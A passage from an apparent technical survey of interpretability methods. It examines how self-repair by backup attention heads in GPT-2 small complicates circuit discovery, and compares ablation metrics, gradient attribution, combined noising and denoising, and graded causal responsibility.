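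If repair is complete, circuits are also no easier to find by ablation under preemption than under overdetermination, because removing either the primary or the backup alone doesn't change the output. Measuring each head's direct effect in the intact run gives the search a starting point under preemption, because it reveals a primary that writes the answer regardless of what the backups would do.

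The remaining premise, about simultaneous overdetermination, rests on the idea that effects in a network usually add. The effects of the name movers and their backups don't, since removing all eleven heads together does about twice as much damage as the separate removals combined. But idle backups would produce the same excess damage, so this result undermines Mueller's reason without showing that his conclusion was wrong.

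### How much partial repair matters

Rushing and Nanda give a reason to worry less about self-repair when building circuits. A researcher has to decide only whether a component belongs in the circuit, so the exact size of its effect matters less. A few components matter far more than the rest, so even when self-repair hides a large fraction of a component's effect, it rarely changes which ones count as important. A head with 20 times the typical effect would still have 6 times the typical effect after 70% repair.

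They also list limits to this reply. On narrow sets of prompts, or with some methods, repair may be complete or may overshoot. If the extent of repair differs between components, those near the cutoff may end up on the wrong side. The Mary and John task uses such a narrow set of prompts. Removing the name movers there does about as much damage as removing the matched random sets of heads that Gong and colleagues used as a control, whereas removing the heads that mark the repeated name lowers the margin by 1.31. A ranking by damage would therefore rate the heads that write most of the answer about the same as heads picked at random.

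The reply also applies only to components whose importance is hidden by self-repair. It doesn't help with the backups, which matter little in the intact model but which a circuit must include to predict the effects of ablations.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria because they saw that matching the intact model was too weak a test. They run a circuit C by replacing the output of every component outside it with an average. F(C) is the circuit's margin on the Mary and John task, averaged over prompts, and F(M) is the full model's. C∖K is the circuit with the components in K also removed.

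- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Completeness: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every subset K of the circuit.
- Minimality: for every component v in the circuit, there is some K for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

"Interpretability in the Wild" motivates completeness with a model that runs two identical subcircuits in parallel and gives the answer if either succeeds. A circuit containing only one of them is perfectly faithful. But removing that subcircuit from both the circuit and the model leaves the circuit with nothing while the model still has the other one, so the gap between their performance is large. Both subcircuits are active in this example, so it is a case of overdetermination, but an idle backup would produce the same gap.

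Gong and colleagues use a related score for one particular removal, that of a set S of primary heads:

D(C) = |[F(M) − F(M∖S)] − [F(C) − F(C∖S)]|

This compares how much margin the model and the circuit each lose, so a constant difference between their margins cancels out. We can see what affects the scores in the four cases where a primary adds 2 to the margin, using a circuit that contains only the primary. This circuit predicts a margin of 2 in the intact run and 0 without the primary.

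| Case | Model's margin, intact and without the primary | Faithfulness gap | Completeness gap, K = primary | D(C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early preemption | 2, 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Overdetermination | 2, 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Partial overdetermination | 2.5, 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Erasure | 0.6, 0 | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 |

Faithfulness can't detect a missing backup that is fully idle or fully redundant. The completeness gap detects every kind of missing backup but not missing erasers. D(C) responds to both, so a high value could mean that the circuit lacks an eraser rather than a backup.

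Minimality is even weaker evidence of a head's role. A backup passes because K may contain the name movers, which is how Wang and colleagues justified including the eight backups. An eraser passes too, because the score ignores the sign of the change. Every head in the circuit changed the margin by at least 1% of its original value for some K, but this doesn't show that the head was active in the intact run or that it favoured the answer.

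### What the scores were

The circuit of Wang and colleagues has 26 heads and a faithfulness gap of 0.46, or 13% of the full model's margin of 3.56. They compared it with a naive circuit that leaves out the backups, the negative name movers and some other heads. They call the two gaps comparable, but the naive circuit's was smaller, at 0.1. One plausible reason is that the naive circuit omits both heads that help the correct answer and heads that oppose it, and the effects of these omissions partly cancel. A researcher judging by faithfulness alone would have preferred the circuit without the backups.

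The full circuit passed completeness tests that removed random subsets or whole classes of heads, while the same tests exposed a gap between the naive circuit and the model. But when Wang and colleagues searched head by head for the subsets that produced the largest gaps, they found gaps of up to 3.09 for the full circuit, or 87% of the original margin, and the naive circuit did about equally badly. Most of these subsets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation. The full circuit therefore can't be relied on to predict the effects of arbitrary ablations, though this result doesn't show that it is missing further backups.

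Gong and colleagues measured D(C) with the three name movers as S:

| Circuit | D(C) |
|---|---|
| Primary circuit | 0.47 |
| Primary circuit plus eight random heads | 0.50 |
| Documented circuit, with the known backups | 0.30 |
| Primary circuit plus the eight heads whose effect grew most | 0.24 |
| Primary circuit plus the eight heads with the largest effect after the removal | 0.18 |

Comparing the first and third rows shows that including the backups closes about a third of the gap. The heads that Gong and colleagues selected close half of it. Those eight heads, in the last row, have the lowest incompleteness, but on average only one of them is a documented backup, and freezing them after removing the name movers reduced the margin by just 0.03. So a circuit can score well by reproducing the size of the model's response without containing the heads that produce it.

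Gong and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which they removed their eight heads along with the name movers and compared the result, prompt by prompt, with removing the documented backups and the name movers. They describe the match as close, but the margins differed by 0.99 on average, while the documented removal lowers the margin by only 1.30. The average difference for random heads was 1.24. The match was better on the full distribution over next tokens, where the divergence was 0.17, compared with 0.47 for random heads.

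Removing more heads doesn't always do more damage, which is another obstacle to predicting the effects of ablations from a list of important parts. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of all 144 heads of GPT-2 small with outputs from prompts containing other names, and the margin fell by 3.68. Replacing only the 26 heads of the circuit lowered it by about 4.7. With the circuit's outputs replaced, the remaining heads must on balance have favoured the wrong name. The paper proves that the effect of a joint replacement equals the sum of the separate effects plus an interaction term for every subset of two or more components, so the separate effects predict it only when those terms are negligible or cancel out.

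### Gradients and the freezing of layers

Running one ablation per component takes a lot of compute in a large model, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients. This method, called attribution patching, takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all components together. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, showed how self-repair can make these estimates wrong. If a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, a small approximation error can make the estimate orders of magnitude too small. Their remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. Blocking the gradient is equivalent to holding the layer at its intact output, so GradDrop approximates a freezing test with little compute.

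In Pythia-12B, GradDrop recovered three neurons whose effects the ordinary estimate had badly underestimated. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, a sign of strong cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so the cancellation must have been between its indirect effects.

GradDrop can recover a primary component's effect when erasure or preemption hides it, but it doesn't distinguish the two. If an eraser removes 0.7 of whatever the primary writes, the primary's gradient is 0.3, and it rises to 1 when the eraser's layer is frozen. If an idle backup makes up smoothly for any loss, the gradient is 0, and it rises to 1 when the backup's layer is frozen. Freezing one layer at a time recovers only part of the effect when the repair is spread over several layers, as it is in GPT-2 small. A gradient describes the response to a tiny change, so a backup that activates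 only after heavy damage causes no cancellation, and the ordinary estimate already captures the primary's effect.

GradDrop is weak at finding the backups themselves, because an idle head's output in the intact model contains nothing for the estimate to detect. Gong and colleagues found that it ranked a documented backup above another head with probability 0.665, against 0.941 for their own method. When they took the difference between gradient estimates computed with and without the name movers, the figure rose to 0.938. The information about the backups comes from comparing the two states, and a gradient works nearly as well as a full ablation for that comparison.

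Kramár and colleagues accept that self-repair may add false negatives to the total effect, which their method approximates, but they doubt that researchers always need to recover them. Computing the direct effect of every component takes little compute, so researchers can find a head that writes the answer without an approximation. They also found that cancellation varies a lot between prompts and that GradDrop helps less when they average over many prompts. They recommend GradDrop mainly for single pairs of prompts, which suits questions about the cause of one output.

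In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) reports a more serious failure on two algorithmic tasks, reversing and sorting sequences. The rank correlation between gradient scores and ablation effects was 0.72 for reversal and 0.27 for sorting, and as low as −0.18 for individual training runs. Gradient scores overrated components in early layers and underrated those in late layers. Removing one of the overrated components did little, but removing them together did 14 times the damage expected from the separate removals.

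We can't tell from the excess alone whether the redundant parts were active together, but the large gradients in Ye's result are a further clue. If the components were all active and their combined effect had reached a ceiling, their gradients would be near zero, because a small change in one would make no difference. A large gradient with a small ablation effect fits better with a primary component whose backups respond only to substantial damage. The experiments don't settle the question, and they used algorithmic tasks, not ordinary text.

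### Combining two kinds of patching

Other remedies look for the redundant components by combining denoising, which copies a component's original output into a run on an altered prompt, with its reverse, noising. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) classifies the connections into a component by how they combine. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs any one of them, and an ADDER gate sums them. Noising finds every input of an AND gate, because losing any one disables the gate, but misses inputs of an OR gate, while denoising does the opposite. Both find the inputs of an ADDER gate. The paper therefore builds one circuit with each method and identifies each connection's type by whether it appears in the noising circuit, the denoising circuit or both.

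Vaidyanathan and colleagues turn the disagreement between the methods into a number. If Y(original) and Y(altered) are the outputs of the two unmodified runs, the interaction term for a component is:

INT = Y(original) − Y(altered, component restored) − Y(original, component replaced) + Y(altered)

This is the effect of noising minus the effect of denoising. The next table applies both ideas to the later component in the four cases, assuming that no component favours either name on the altered prompt.

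| Later component | Drop from noising | Rise from denoising | Type of connection | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle backup | 0 | 0 | None, both methods miss it | 0 |
| Fully active backup, capped output | 0 | 2 | OR | −2 |
| Partly active backup | 0.5 | 0.5 | ADDER | 0 |
| Eraser | −1.4 | −1.4 | ADDER | 0 |

Combining the methods therefore solves the problem of overdetermination but not early preemption. Mueller recommended it for redundant causes in general, but it would not work for backup heads that really were preempted, as he supposes they are. For those, the researcher has to remove the primary head first. The classification also groups a partly active backup with an eraser unless someone checks the sign.

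On GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the backup heads have a small noising effect because a negative interaction suppresses it. If that effect is still positive, as Gong and colleagues measured, the denoising effect must be positive and larger. Copying a backup's intact output into another run therefore pushes that run towards the right name, which an idle head's output could not do. This independently supports the view that the backups were partly active. The interaction could be negative because of a ceiling, as in the table, or because of later heads and normalisation.

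The size of INT depends on the altered prompt. When the alteration only swapped the two names, ranking heads by noising and by denoising gave nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.919. The correlation was 0.509 with three unrelated names, and it fell to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. Denoising can't replace noising, because it assigns almost no effect to the heads that detect a repeated name, which matter only when other heads are active too. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also tested 129 small transformers that a compiler built from known programs, a common benchmark for circuit discovery. In 99 of them the interaction was effectively zero everywhere, so a method could do well on this benchmark and still fail on a model with backups.

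When Chen and colleagues applied their method to GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task, OR gates almost always received their inputs from heads with the same function, and removing one input changed the output little. Because denoising had picked out these connections, each must have carried a useful signal in the intact run. Together, these two facts point to full overdetermination at components inside the network rather than at the final output, and a saturated attention pattern could provide the ceiling. That would be the kind of case Mueller had not seen. The evidence is not conclusive, because the labels depend on where the researchers cut off each circuit. They gave the two circuits equal numbers of connections, and a connection that narrowly misses one cutoff and passes the other may be mislabeled.

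The combined circuits were more complete, in that removing them hurt the model more, and they varied less between runs with different random seeds. They were no more faithful than circuits built by noising alone, and Chen and colleagues concede that this makes it hard to show that the combined circuits are better. The lack of improvement in faithfulness is expected, since a circuit can omit a fully redundant component without becoming less faithful.

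### Degrees of responsibility

A circuit diagram either includes a component or leaves it out. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a graded alternative in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). Their degree of responsibility is 0 for anything that is not a cause and 1/(k + 1) for a cause, where k is the smallest number of other variables one must change from their actual values to make the outcome depend on it. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other votes must change before any one vote is decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the result is 6 to 5, each voter in the majority has a degree of 1. The measure uses the earlier Halpern-Pearl definition of causation, not the modified one of 2015.

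On this version, the measure separates two cases that ablation can't. In early preemption, the answer depends on the primary head once the analyst holds the backup at its actual value of 0. Nothing has to change, so k is 0 and the primary has a degree of 1, while the backup has a degree of 0. In overdetermination, the analyst has to switch the backup off before the answer depends on the primary, so each head has a degree of 1/2. But if k included every variable that the analyst holds fixed, even at its actual value, the primary would score 1/2 in both cases.

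Partial overdetermination is less satisfactory. In the earlier example, the primary adds 2 to the margin and the backup adds 0.5. If the answer requires only a margin above 0, each head has a degree of 1/2, although the primary wrote four times as much as the backup. If the answer requires a margin above 1, the primary's degree rises to 1. The backup's degree is then 0 if the primary can only be on or off, and 1/2 if the primary could have written an intermediate amount such as 0.8.

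Erasers cause a different problem. Even when other components are enough for the answer, freezing the eraser can make the answer depend on the primary, which then has degree 1. The primary also has degree 1 in early preemption, but here the other components, not a backup, would have preserved the answer without it.

On a real prompt, the degree also depends on how many heads contribute to the answer. Suppose GPT-2 small has a margin of 2.4 and each of its three name movers contributes 0.9. With everything else frozen, removing two of them leaves 0.6 and removing all three leaves −0.3. Each name mover then has a degree of 1/3, if the analyst considers changes only to these heads. On a prompt with a margin of 3.0, removing all three leaves 0.3, and the model loses the answer only if a backup head that contributes 0.4 is also removed. All four heads then have a degree of 1/4, because the measure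 counts the heads that must change and ignores how much each one contributes.
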